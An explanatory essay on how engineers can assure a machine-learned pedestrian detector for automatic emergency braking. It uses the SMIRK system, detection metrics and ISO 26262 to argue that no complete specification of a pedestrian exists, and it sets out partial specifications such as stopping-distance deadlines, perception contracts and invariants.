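# Assuring machine-learned object recognition in live image streams when no complete specification exists

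## What a camera-based recognition component does and what assuring it means

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not braked, or has not braked hard enough. To do this for pedestrians, the car needs a perception component, which turns sensor data into statements about objects, such as "pedestrian, 20 m ahead". Nobody can define a pedestrian completely enough to program the recognition by hand, so engineers train a model on example images. Assuring the resulting system means establishing justified confidence that it is safe enough to use.

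In the United States, 6,272 pedestrians died in motor-vehicle crashes in 2019, and 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). This rule from the country's road-safety regulator requires automatic braking for pedestrians on all new light vehicles. The requirement applies at speeds up to 45 mph (72 km/h), as Harris, Cheatum and Brown explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026). On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. In the agency's preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars, the systems had struggled at high speed and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

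A car travelling at 50 km/h has one forward-facing camera that records 30 images, or frames, a second. The car covers 13.9 m each second, or 46 cm between frames. If its brakes take 0.3 seconds to engage and then slow it at 8 m/s² on a dry road, it needs about 16 m to stop. A pedestrian standing in the lane 55 m ahead therefore appears in about 80 frames before the last moment at which braking can prevent contact. Someone who steps out 20 m ahead appears in about eight. An encounter is one such meeting with one pedestrian, from when the person first becomes visible until they no longer matter.

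The closest published match to this car is SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built the system, presented it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, and published its full safety documentation, including its raw error counts.

### From pixels to brakes

A high-definition frame has 1920 × 1080 pixels with three colour values each, or 6,220,800 numbers in total. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how a self-driving car processes these numbers to recognise road signs, and the steps for pedestrians are the same. In the first step, preprocessing, software evens out the light, removes sensor noise and shrinks the image to a size the next stage can handle. Shrinking leaves fewer pixels for each object. SMIRK works with frames of 752 × 480 pixels,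 and with its lens an adult 50 m away is about 30 pixels tall.

The reduced image goes to the detector, a learned model that marks objects with a box, a class and a confidence score. SMIRK uses a detector from the YOLO family ("You Only Look Once"), which processes each image in a single pass. The detector divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes for each cell, each with a score and a class. Several cells usually produce a box for the same person, so a last step compares the overlaps and deletes the duplicates. The output might be one box near the middle of the image with the class "pedestrian" and the score 0.83.

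After the detector draws a box around an object in the image, further software estimates the object's position on the road and links detections from successive frames into a track, which gives a direction and a speed. Paterson and colleagues store this information in an object database, which has finite capacity and so has to merge some entries and discard others. A correct detection can still be lost or wrongly merged at this stage. The decision component then works out whether and when the car and the pedestrian will collide. At 20 m and 13.9 m/s, the time to collision is 1.4 seconds, and the car should already be braking.

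SMIRK arranges the chain differently because it also has a radar. The radar first finds an object, and the system passes the latest camera image to the detector only if the time to collision is below four seconds. If the detector reports a pedestrian, a second model checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules checks whether the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in the air. If both checks pass, the car brakes at full power. The recognition step took a median of 22 milliseconds and a maximum of 51.6, which fits within the 100 milliseconds between images at SMIRK's 10 frames a second. At 30 frames a second, a new image would arrive every 33 milliseconds, before the slowest cases had finished.

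### Learning from labelled examples

Supervised learning fits a function to examples with known answers. In the notation of Paterson and colleagues, the training set consists of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Each x is an image, written as a list of pixel values, and each y is its label. For a detector, the label gives the boxes and classes that a correct output would contain. The method assumes that some unknown function f produced the labels, so that y = f(x), and searches for a function h that approximates f.

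The search adjusts the parameters of the function h, about 7.5 million of them in SMIRK's detector. The training program runs h on some images, computes a loss (a number for how far the outputs are from the labels), shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with the next images. It can compute the loss only for labelled images. For all other images, developers rely on generalisation, the hope that a function that fits the examples also fits images outside them.

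Developers therefore hold back some of their labelled images. They use training data to set the model's parameters, validation data to compare versions and choose settings during development, and test data to measure the finished model. The test results are unbiased only if nobody has used the test data to make choices about the model. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study for Britain's nuclear regulator, adds that training data should match the deployment task both in the kinds of object and in how often each occurs, while test data may have a different mix. The study also assumes that the model stops learning before it enters service, since one that keeps learning can become unsafe later. The same assumption holds for the example car.

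Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so it is easy to spoil the separation between data sets by accident. Borg and colleagues kept all frames of a sequence together when they split the data into training and validation sets. They also gave each data set its own simulated people. The child and the construction worker appeared only in the final set, which they call verification data. Engineers who had taken no part in development ran the test on that set.

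### Counting right and wrong detections

Whether a predicted box counts as correct depends on how well it fits the labelled box. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector reports a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With a shift of 20 pixels, the IoU falls to 2,000 / 6,000, or 0.33.

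Borg and colleagues required at least 0.5. Under that rule the second box is a false positive, although there is a pedestrian inside it and braking would be right. They report that newcomers to their project found this hard to grasp, and they reserved the term "ghost braking" for the case that matters on the road. A box can also fit well and the car still fail to stop in time.

Two ratios summarise the counts. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of pedestrians present that the detector found. Both depend on the confidence threshold, the score below which the system ignores a box. Suppose a small test set contains 20 pedestrians:

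| Threshold | Boxes reported | Correct | False detections | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | 19 | 11 | 1 | 19/30 = 0.63 | 19/20 = 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 18 | 6 | 2 | 18/24 = 0.75 | 18/20 = 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 14 | 1 | 6 | 14/15 = 0.93 | 14/20 = 0.70 |

Raising the confidence threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, so developers need a better model to reduce both. Counting true negatives isn't useful, because every empty patch of every image would be one. Developers therefore report false positives per image rather than a false positive rate.

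For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues used 27,843 validation images to set the threshold at 0.448, aiming for no more than one false positive per thousand images. On the verification data, the detector produced 330 false positives in 158,066 images with the object within 80 m, about twice the target rate. Roughly half were pyramids, a shape absent from the training images. The threshold alone was enough to meet the target only on data like the validation images. On the verification data, the system also needed the second model, which rejects unfamiliar images.

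The same 158,066 images gave 151,976 correct detections and 210 misses, for a precision of 0.998 and a recall of 0.999. These figures are excellent, but they come from a simulated country road in clear daylight with never more than one person on it. Even in these conditions, recall was only 0.84 in the 1,031 images of the full verification set where the pedestrian's bounding box touched the edge of the frame, as it does when someone is just entering the field of view. Those images make up half a percent of the set, too few to noticeably lower the overall recall.

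### Two ways to cause harm

A hazard is a behaviour or condition of a system that can lead to harm. Borg and colleagues identified two for SMIRK, and the example car shares them. The system may fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it may brake hard when there is none, which is called ghost braking. They rated failing to brake as more severe, with a high risk of death, but also as more controllable, since the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill by causing a rear-end collision, and the driver has practically no chance to counteract it.

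Evidence on the second hazard is mixed. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* reports that when NHTSA opened an investigation into false braking by Freightliner and Western Star trucks in 2023, it had reviewed hundreds of reports, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Truck drivers have told the agency that their trucks braked for shadows. But the cause has not been established in each case, and the camera may not be at fault. Paccar, for example, recalled more than 6,000 trucks because software had the wrong mounting position for the radar.

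The problem has been milder in Teslas. In 2026, NHTSA closed its inquiry into unexpected braking in nearly 695,000 of them, citing a low demonstrated risk and a fall in reported incidents from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025, according to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026). The braking occurred under cruise control and Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance package, and typically slowed the car by 10 to 20 mph, according to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026). A false detection would be more dangerous in an emergency system that brakes at full power, so severity depends on how the car responds to false detections at least as much as on how often they occur.

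### The vocabulary of assurance

A safety requirement states what the system must or must not do to control a hazard. SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, which rules out both failing to brake for a missed pedestrian and braking for one who isn't there. Engineers then derive limits for the detector, such as a miss rate of at most 7 percent within 50 m.

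How to choose such figures is less settled than their precision suggests. Paterson and colleagues sketch a derivation for stop signs. They start from the number of signs that a careful and competent driver would miss per thousand miles, account for how many signs the car meets, and then work out how many frames of detection per sign the car needs to respond safely. Their illustrative result permits false detections in just under 1 percent of frames. At 30 frames a second, that would allow nearly 18 a minute, so the later stages of the chain have to filter out almost all of them. Borg and colleagues took their accuracy target, 93 percent within 80 m, from a worked example in published guidance and checked in simulation that it sufficed.

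Every requirement applies within an operating domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. SMIRK's domain is limited to single-lane rural roads, speeds up to 70 km/h, clear daytime weather and at most one pedestrian. A narrow domain makes evidence easier to collect but the product less useful. SMIRK's excludes driving in the dark, when most pedestrian deaths in the United States occur. The example car's domain would need to include town streets by day and night.

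Verification checks whether the system meets its stated requirements. Validation checks whether meeting them is enough. In the automotive standard ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any technical fault, validation includes searching for dangerous situations that nobody has listed. This sense of validation is unrelated to the "validation data" used in machine learning. SMIRK's simulated drives show why both verification and validation are necessary. In all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, the system recognised the pedestrian and began to brake at the first possible frame, as required, but two still ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car, travelling at 16 m/s, had barely slowed when they collided.

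A safety case brings the evidence together in a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context. SMIRK's safety case draws on 34 separate items, from the hazard analysis to the test logs, even for its minimal domain. The largest body of independent evidence about the detector is the set of 208,884 verification images. The example car's camera delivers as many frames in just under two hours of driving, and they may all differ from the tested images. The safety case therefore also has to justify relying on the component for images that nobody has tested.

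## Why a pedestrian cannot be fully specified

Engineers trust ordinary software on untested inputs because they have a complete specification, a statement that fixes the one correct output for every permitted input. In the example car, one function divides the distance to an object by the closing speed to get the time to collision. An engineer reads the code, compares it with the formula and concludes that it is right even for pairs of numbers that nobody has tested. Engineers cannot check the pedestrian detector this way, because nobody has a formula for "pedestrian".

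Conventional assurance checks every design step against a complete specification. "Pedestrian" is a human category, and human categories have no complete set of conditions that settles every case, so nobody can write a complete specification for a pedestrian detector. The conventional check therefore fails for it. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, 2012) made this argument for driver assistance in general. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) applied it to machine learning and to pedestrians.

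### Checking each step against the one above

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety, or protection against hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. Under this standard, engineers list the hazards and set a safety goal for each. They refine the goals into functional, then technical, then software requirements, and finally into code. At each level, they check that the new description satisfies the level above and does not contradict it. If this is true at every level, the code meets the safety goals. Salay and Czarnecki point out that this works only if the safety requirements are complete, and that aerospace practice relies on the same assumption.

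Each refinement also depends on a model of the world. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate this with the airbag. The safety goal is that the airbag opens in an accident, but software cannot measure "an accident", so engineers substitute an acceleration above some threshold. In a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009, a pothole produced such an acceleration, and the airbag opened and caused an accident, although the software had met its specification. The model was too simple because it did not distinguish a pothole from an accident. It was still complete, because it defined a response to every acceleration, and engineers could study in advance where it would fail.

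Engineers sometimes add indicators that make one interpretation of an ambiguous signal more likely but not certain. The resulting model is probabilistic, and ISO 26262 gave little guidance on such models. The standard covers probabilities for random hardware failures, for which manufacturers have plenty of failure-rate data, but no commonly accepted data of that kind existed for errors of interpretation.

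Object recognition poses a greater problem because its model is underspecified. Engineers cannot describe all objects and their classes, so they fit a general family of functions to samples. The software requirements then describe only the general machinery. Tests can show that the artificial neurons and the learning algorithm work as designed, but a network that recognises cats would pass the same tests. Spanfelner and colleagues call this a gap in the chain between the safety goal and the software requirements. They illustrate the danger with a straight line that closely fits a handful of samples although the true relation is a sine wave. No change to the line's parameters will make it follow the wave, and engineers cannot detect the problem from the samples alone.

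They still think a manufacturer can justify such a system by showing statistically that the remaining errors are rare enough, provided everyone involved accepts that some errors will remain. Their argument leaves open whether statistical evidence can replace the kind it rules out.

### Conditions that almost define a pedestrian

A complete definition of a pedestrian would be a condition that is both sufficient, meaning that everything that meets it is a pedestrian, and necessary, meaning that every pedestrian meets it. Salay and Czarnecki give one example of each. Their sufficient condition is that the object has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and in a standing posture. This is not necessary, because a person in a wheelchair does not meet it. Their necessary condition is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.44 m) tall. This is not sufficient, because most dogs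 and litter bins are also shorter than that.

The wheelchair, missing arm, hidden head and mannequin in the table below come from their discussion, and the other rows extend it.

| Object in the camera's view | Standing, with two legs, two arms, torso and head? | Under 8 feet? | Pedestrian? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a wheelchair | No | Yes | Yes |
| Person with one arm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Person with their head behind a branch | Not visibly | Yes | Yes |
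| Person in a bulky animal costume | Not visibly | Yes | Yes |
| Mannequin in a shop window | Yes | Yes | No |
| Life-size person on a poster | In the picture, yes | Yes | No |
| Reflection of a person in a window | In the picture, yes | Yes | Not at that place |
| Performer on tall stilts | Yes | No | Yes |

Both conditions have exceptions. The mannequin has the right body and posture, so the body condition is not strictly sufficient, and the performer on stilts exceeds the height limit. Salay and Czarnecki allow for this by saying that each condition holds "with high likelihood", which makes both good rules of thumb. To exclude the mannequin, they suggest the rule that a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window. But in a camera image, a person on the pavement in front of a window appears surrounded by the window frame, so the rule would need to distinguish "in" from "in front of" and define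 a shop window.

The two conditions leave undecided everything under 8 feet that does not visibly have a standing human body, including dogs, bins, wheelchair users and people half hidden by parked cars. Engineers can add conditions to decide more of these cases, and such partial specifications are useful, but a complete specification would have to decide all of them.

### From legs to pixels

Even where the body condition gives the right answer, a computer cannot apply it as it stands. Salay and Czarnecki translate it into formal logic. In slightly simplified form, image I shows a pedestrian if it contains parts l, l′, a, a′, t and h such that

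Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, a, a′, t, h) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

A program can evaluate "and" (∧) and "is not the same as" (≠), but it cannot evaluate Leg(l) until somebody states which arrangements of pixel values are legs. That is no easier than stating which ones are pedestrians. A leg may be bare, in trousers, under a long coat, behind a pram or crossed over the other one. In SMIRK's images, each leg of an adult 50 m away is a blur about 15 pixels long. Defining a leg as a thigh, a knee and a shin only adds three more undefined terms. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem: the definition explains one concept that nobody can specify by using others that nobody can specify either.

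The height condition is numerical, but an image does not record height in metres. An adult at 50 m and a figure half as tall at 25 m fill the same number of pixel rows. The program needs the distance to apply the limit, and with a single camera it has to estimate the distance too.

One option is to describe the body in a form closer to the image, such as a wire-frame figure with movable joints. This figure captures what people mean by the body condition, and a program can try to fit it to the pixels. Researchers have detected pedestrians this way with deformable part models. Engineers can inspect the figure and see roughly what it covers, but developers still train part of such a model on examples, so the figure reduces the role of learning without removing it.

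### Family resemblance

None of this proves that a cleverer definition is impossible. The claim that human categories lack one comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He asked what all games have in common and answered that no single feature makes them games. Instead, he found "a complicated network of similarities overlapping and criss-crossing" (quoted in Manser's *Games and Family Resemblances*). In an example from Topological Media Lab's *Aphorism 65-69*, poker and chess both have clear rules and reward practice, but they differ in other respects, and in those respects each resembles some other game. Wittgenstein compared this to the way family members resemble one another in build, features and gait, though no one trait is common to them all.

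McGinn, in *Family Resemblance*, thinks the idea of family resemblance is misconceived and should be dropped, noting that Wittgenstein introduced the phrase casually and never used it again in the same book. But McGinn does not dispute that only various similarities unite games, and the argument about pedestrians depends only on that point.

Psychological research also supports this. When Eleanor Rosch asked people in the 1970s to rate how well items represented their categories, they rated a robin as a much better example of a bird than a penguin. Rouder and Ratcliff later compared theories in which people categorise by rules with theories in which they categorise by remembered examples. Salay and Czarnecki conclude from this later work that rules only partly capture categories like "pedestrian" and that examples have to supply the rest.

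This evidence shows how people sort things, but it does not show that no definition exists. Biologists can define birds, and a penguin fully meets the definition even though people rate it a poor example. "Pedestrian" may be closer to "bird" than to "game" in this respect. A traffic law could define a pedestrian as any person on foot or in a wheelchair, which would leave few cases on the road in doubt. The premise that human categories have no complete definition is therefore weaker than it first appears. The argument still holds because the detector needs a definition in terms of pixels, and a definition in words does not supply one.

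### Three obstacles that are easy to confuse

Learned recognition can be hard to assure because the concept is vague, because the concept is clear but nobody can list all its appearances, or because nobody can understand how the model works. These problems need different remedies, but discussions often conflate them.

A concept is vague if people who can see a case clearly still disagree about whether the concept applies. Someone stepping off a bicycle is a borderline pedestrian, and so is a child on a scooter. The manufacturer can remove this vagueness for the purposes of braking by stating in its labelling instructions that both count as pedestrians. The choice of label may hardly matter, since the car should brake for both anyway.

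The costume, the branch and the poster pose a different problem. Nobody who walked up to the person in the bear costume would doubt that there was a person inside. The concept is clear, but nobody can list all the pixel patterns that such a person can produce, or write rules that describe them. Defining "pedestrian" more precisely would not solve this problem, which prevents a complete specification for the detector.

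A model is unreadable if engineers cannot follow how it arrives at its outputs. SMIRK's detector, which has millions of parameters, is clearly unreadable. This problem is separate from the lack of a complete specification. A neural network trained to compute the time to collision would be hard to read, but a test could compare every answer with the formula, which is a complete specification. Conversely, Salay and Czarnecki observe that if a pedestrian classifier were readable, a reviewer could spot bad logic in it without a specification, because every human is an expert on recognising pedestrians.

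*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses a broader term, the semantic gap, for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. Burton and colleagues attribute the gap to three causes: complex and unpredictable surroundings, a complex and unpredictable system, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system. The appearances of pedestrians, which cannot all be listed, fall under the first cause. The vagueness of "pedestrian" lies in people's intentions, which Burton and colleagues describe as implicit and ambiguous. They count the system's complexity as a cause, although the time-to-collision network shows that a model people cannot interpret can still have a good specification. The transfer of decisions matters less in the example car, which has a driver, than in a car with nobody to take over, where the specification must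 cover every situation a driver would have judged.

Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning only moves the difficulty created by the semantic gap. Developers no longer have to write down what they cannot express, but they have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches the intention. In their illustration, a model gives a patch of one video frame an 83 percent probability of being a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives the same object 26 percent for a human and 67 percent for a road sign. Anyone can see the error, but engineers had no written requirement against which they could have caught it beforehand.

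### How many methods remain usable

Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure how much of ISO 26262 each obstacle prevents a developer from using. They used the first edition, published in 2011, whose part on software lists 83 methods. These include verification methods, such as walking through the code or proving properties of it, and testing methods, such as running the software on cases derived from its requirements. The standard grades methods as recommended or highly recommended for each of four risk levels.

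They gave each recommended method a weight of 1 and each highly recommended method a weight of 2. They then judged whether each method would still be applicable without a specification, or with an unreadable model. The score for a risk level is the total weight of the methods that remain applicable, divided by the total weight of all methods of that type. For example, if a group contained methods with weights 2, 2 and 1, and only one of the heavier methods no longer applied, the score would be 3/5, or 0.6. The published figures are averages of the scores for the four risk levels, which differed very little.

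| Situation | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but an unreadable model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods cannot be used. An unreadable model rules out three quarters of the verification methods but almost none of the testing methods, since a tester can compare outputs with requirements without looking inside the model.

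The example car's detector has neither a complete specification nor a readable model, and Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that combination. A method that works when both are missing must also work when only one is, so their figures imply a combined score of at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

These numbers are not accurate to two decimal places. Salay and Czarnecki print the totals but not their judgement on each method, so nobody can check the individual decisions. They count each method as either applicable or not, although they say elsewhere that requirements-based testing works for whatever a partial specification covers. They also weight each method by how strongly the standard recommends it, but a strongly recommended method may contribute little to a particular safety case. Interface and resource tests, for example, apply to learned components unchanged, but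 they show only that the detector exchanges data correctly and finishes in time, so a detector that missed every pedestrian could pass both. The loss for recognition itself is probably greater than half.

### Whether the training set is the specification

One could argue that the labelled images are the detector's specification, since the labels record judgements that the engineers could not have put into a rule. Spanfelner and colleagues describe the sample data as a partial specification, and they say that from the software designer's point of view, any implementation that handles the samples correctly is basically correct.

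A training set cannot replace a specification, because it constrains only its own members, while a specification is valuable for safety because it constrains a potentially unlimited set of inputs, including those nobody has seen. A program that stored every training image with its label and answered "no pedestrian" to any other image would satisfy the training set perfectly, but a car relying on it would not brake for anyone on a real road. SMIRK's detector mistook pyramids for pedestrians, and nothing in its training images had ruled them out.

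Collecting more images helps, but it does not make the specification complete. Spanfelner and colleagues note that even thousands of hours of classified driving would cover only a very small part of all possible situations. The images are also not guaranteed to be representative, and Salay and Czarnecki add that the most dangerous cases tend to be rare and so are easily under-represented. They also argue that training is not verification. The training procedure itself produces a good fit to the training set, so that fit is little evidence of how the model will perform on other images.

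Treating data as the specification would cause problems even for images in the set, because a wrong label would become correct by definition and any failed test would breach the specification. Under ISO 26262, every failure on a known input is serious, because programmers can always correct software for an input they know about. Each of SMIRK's 210 misses on its verification images would then be a defect to investigate. No useful detector meets that standard. Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose to specify the data set itself, stating which conditions it must cover and giving the riskier ones more weight. Such requirements can be written and checked, but they describe the evidence developers must collect and do not specify how the detector must behave on new images.

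### Whether "detect any obstacle" would do

A second reply is that the car does not need the category. It should not hit anything solid, so it could brake for every obstacle without identifying which ones are pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki argue that engineers could specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters" precisely and program it with radar or lidar, which measures distances with laser light. This requirement is stronger than pedestrian detection, since every pedestrian is an obstacle. They would also require developers to show, before using machine learning for a safety requirement, that an ordinary program could not do the job acceptably.

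For the example car, 10 m is too short. At 50 km/h the car covers about 4 m before its brakes engage. Braking at 8 m/s² over the remaining 6 m, it would still hit the obstacle at roughly 36 km/h. A longer range is possible in principle, but the proposal also requires a second sensor because the car has only a camera, which does not measure distance directly.

The bigger difficulty is that "obstacle" also needs interpretation. Spanfelner and colleagues describe a radar-based emergency brake that might mistake drink cans or gully covers for cars, because the radar does not register height. A different sensor could solve that problem, but they doubt it would solve the general one. Their extreme case is the dummy car that manufacturers use in braking tests, which looks like a vehicle to the sensor but does no damage in a collision. The braking system must identify what the car should not hit,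 but the sensor detects only what reflects its signal. One remedy they mention is to react only to moving objects, but a pedestrian braking system that did this would not brake for a person standing still in the lane.

A requirement to detect every obstacle rules out misses but does not limit false detections, each of which can cause ghost braking. Limiting them would require specifying which reflections do not count as obstacles, and a list of harmless objects is as hard to complete as a list of pedestrians. An obstacle is still easier to specify than a pedestrian, because "a solid object more than 20 cm high in the car's path" refers to physical quantities that a suitable sensor can measure, and no one has found a comparable description of a pedestrian. Obstacle detection can therefore be added as a design measure to take over part of the pedestrian detector's work.

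It cannot take over the part that depends on what an object will do next. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a car that has identified an object as a pedestrian can plan for unpredictable movement, whereas other objects follow physical laws. They add that when a collision with one of two obstacles is unavoidable, the car has to identify which one is a person. The car has to predict movement far more often than it faces such a choice. A lamp post at the kerb will stay where it is, but a child beside it may move, so the car has to tell them apart before either is in its path.

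## What can be specified instead

Engineers who cannot specify the correct output for every image can still write a partial specification, which rules out many wrong outputs. Salay and Czarnecki propose changing the ISO 26262 rule on software safety requirements so that developers of a learned component must write the strongest partial specification they can, leaving as little as possible to learning. Developers would also have to specify the data.

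For the example car, such requirements can come from the physics of braking, rules that link images to outputs, the limits of human eyesight, and the data and its labels.

### A deadline set by the stopping distance

The car must stop before it reaches a pedestrian standing in its lane. Suppose half a second passes between the decisive frame and full braking, made up of 0.2 seconds for the software to confirm the detection and 0.3 seconds for the brakes to engage. At a speed of v = 13.9 m/s and a deceleration of a = 8 m/s², the car needs

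v × 0.5 s + v² / 2a = 6.9 m + 12.1 m = 19 m

The perception component must therefore detect the pedestrian while she is at least 19 m away. If she first becomes visible at 40 m, the car covers the intervening 21 m in 1.5 seconds, or about 45 frames. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 26 m, leaving about 30 frames.

The requirement also has to state which encounters it covers. No detector can prevent a collision with someone who steps out 15 m ahead and stands still, because the car could at best slow to about 29 km/h before the impact. Engineers would need a separate requirement for reducing impact speed in such encounters.

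If the detection comes just one frame after the deadline, the car begins braking 46 cm too late and hits the pedestrian at √(2 × 8 × 0.46) = 2.7 m/s, or 10 km/h. A delay of four frames doubles that speed to about 20 km/h.

Overestimating the distance to a pedestrian has the same effect as a delay. Suppose the software estimates distance from the height of the box. With SMIRK's lens, an adult 20 m away is about 75 pixels tall, so a box 5 pixels too short gives an estimate of 21.4 m. At 40 m, the same 5 pixels add more than 6 m. Under the usual scoring rule, a box that covers only the upper half of a pedestrian has an IoU of 0.5 and counts as correct, even though it would double the estimated distance, so engineers need a separate limit on position error, in metres.

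They can build that limit into the braking rule, for example by having the car brake as soon as the reported distance is 21 m or less. The extra 2 m cover an overestimate of up to 1.5 m and the 46 cm the car travels between frames. The perception component must then report a distance of at most d + 1.5 m for a pedestrian in the lane at true distance d, a requirement that doesn't refer to pixels or legs.

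Researchers call the general form of such a requirement a perception contract. It assigns a set M(x) of acceptable outputs to each true state x of the system. The whole system must stay safe as long as every output lies in M(x), and the real component's outputs must lie there, at least in a stated part of the environment. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the idea to aircraft that land by camera. Engineers need to know which states the system can reach to know where the contract must hold, but those states depend on the contract. According to the paper, a very crude overestimate of the reachable states is enough to start with. *Safe AI* (2022) instead derives the set from the controller, by working out which perception outputs the controller can turn into safe behaviour. It presents this as an initial idea that still needs trials on real systems.

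Engineers can prove the first condition mathematically, for example to show that a car will not leave its lane, but they have no such proof for the second. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) checks the second only against recorded inputs and outputs, because the real perception software depends on its surroundings in ways too complex to prove it. So although the contract states exactly what the detector must achieve, the evidence that it does so still comes from samples.

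The contract for the example car is also one-sided. A component that reported a pedestrian 2 m ahead in every frame would satisfy it, but the car would never move. Engineers have to add a limit on false detections and specify a tolerable error rate for both requirements, because no learned detector is free of errors.

### How many misses to tolerate

Physics determines the deadline but not how often the detector may miss it. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) states that a performance requirement should give a detection range for each kind of scenario, with bounds on uncertainty and timing. It says these bounds should follow from the crash risk that a wrong decision creates and how much of that risk is reasonable. The paper gives no figures, and how much risk is reasonable is a judgement about acceptable harm that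 cannot be calculated.

Suppose that in one year a fleet of cars has 10,000 encounters with pedestrians in which the driver does not brake and the system could prevent the collision. There would be 100 collisions if the system misses one pedestrian in 100, and ten if it misses one in 1,000. Without the system there would be 10,000, so even a poor detector looks worthwhile. This comparison assumes that drivers do not become less attentive because they trust the system. It also does not help set the limit on false detections, since ghost braking is a danger the car would not otherwise have. A driverless car has no one else to brake, so the tolerable miss rate has to be far lower.

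These rates are per encounter. Developers cannot convert them to per-frame rates by simple arithmetic, because a detector that misses a person in one frame will often miss the same person in the next.

An average over all pedestrians can also mislead. Gauerhof points out in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* that the method with the best benchmark score may not be good enough, while one with a lower average may be safe if it meets the safety requirements. For example, one detector might miss 2 percent of pedestrians, most of them about 20 m away in the dark, while another misses 10 percent, all of them more than 40 m away. The second has the worse score but is the better choice for a car that needs 19 m to stop.

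### Rules that link images and outputs

Other requirements concern the detector alone. The simplest kind is a pair of conditions. If an input I satisfies the precondition, the input and the output F(I) together must satisfy the postcondition:

for all I: I ⊨ pre ⇒ (I, F(I)) ⊨ post

Here "⊨" means "satisfies". For the example car, the precondition might be that the road is flat and the camera correctly aligned, and the postcondition that every reported pedestrian is under 8 feet (2.44 m) tall. A box 150 pixels high at a distance of 20 m would imply a person 3.5 m tall, which violates the postcondition. Software can check the postcondition in every frame. A violation does not identify its cause, which may be a false detection, a bad distance estimate or a person on stilts, so deleting the box without further checks could turn a correct detection into a miss.

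An invariant is a change to the input that should leave the output as it is. If g is the change, then F(g(I)) = F(I). Salay and Czarnecki's example is a classifier that answers only whether an image contains a pedestrian. Moving the contents of the image one pixel to the right should not alter the answer. A detector also reports where the pedestrian is, so its box should move one pixel to the right as well. This is an equivariant, a change to the input that should produce a particular change g′ in the output:

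F(g(I)) = g′(F(I))

Mirroring the image is another example, since the boxes should then appear in mirrored positions. Confidence scores shift slightly with any change to the pixels, so engineers have to allow a tolerance instead of requiring exact equality.

These invariants are useful because they need no definition of a pedestrian, and a program can check them on unlabelled images by comparing two outputs. But two outputs can agree and both be wrong. For example, a detector that never reports anyone satisfies every invariant. An invariant therefore helps only in combination with some correct answers. If the detector is right about one labelled image and the invariant holds, the detector is also right about all the permitted variations of that image.

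Developers can use such rules at several stages. Before training, the rules help them find invalid labels and generate further examples, and may guide the choice of model. Convolutional networks, for instance, apply the same small filters across the whole image, which helps them recognise an object wherever it appears. During training, developers can add a penalty to the loss for every violation, which reduces violations on the training images but does not guarantee that none occur on other images. After training, testers can search for violations, and in operation the car can check each output and respond to any that breaks a rule.

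Some useful rules are neither invariants nor equivariants. For example, if a detector finds a pedestrian in fog, it should also find her when the fog in the same image is thinner, although the reverse need not hold. Testing this rule takes two runs of the model. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022) introduces a language, Nomos, for rules that relate any number k of runs. The user states how the inputs must be related, writes the code that runs the model on them, and states what must be true of the results. One of the paper's examples, a program that lands a simulated spacecraft, involves 20 runs.

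Knowledge about pedestrians in general, such as the distribution of their heights, can also serve as a constraint. A data set in which half the adults are over 2 m tall must contain an error, although the height distribution cannot show that any single detection is wrong.

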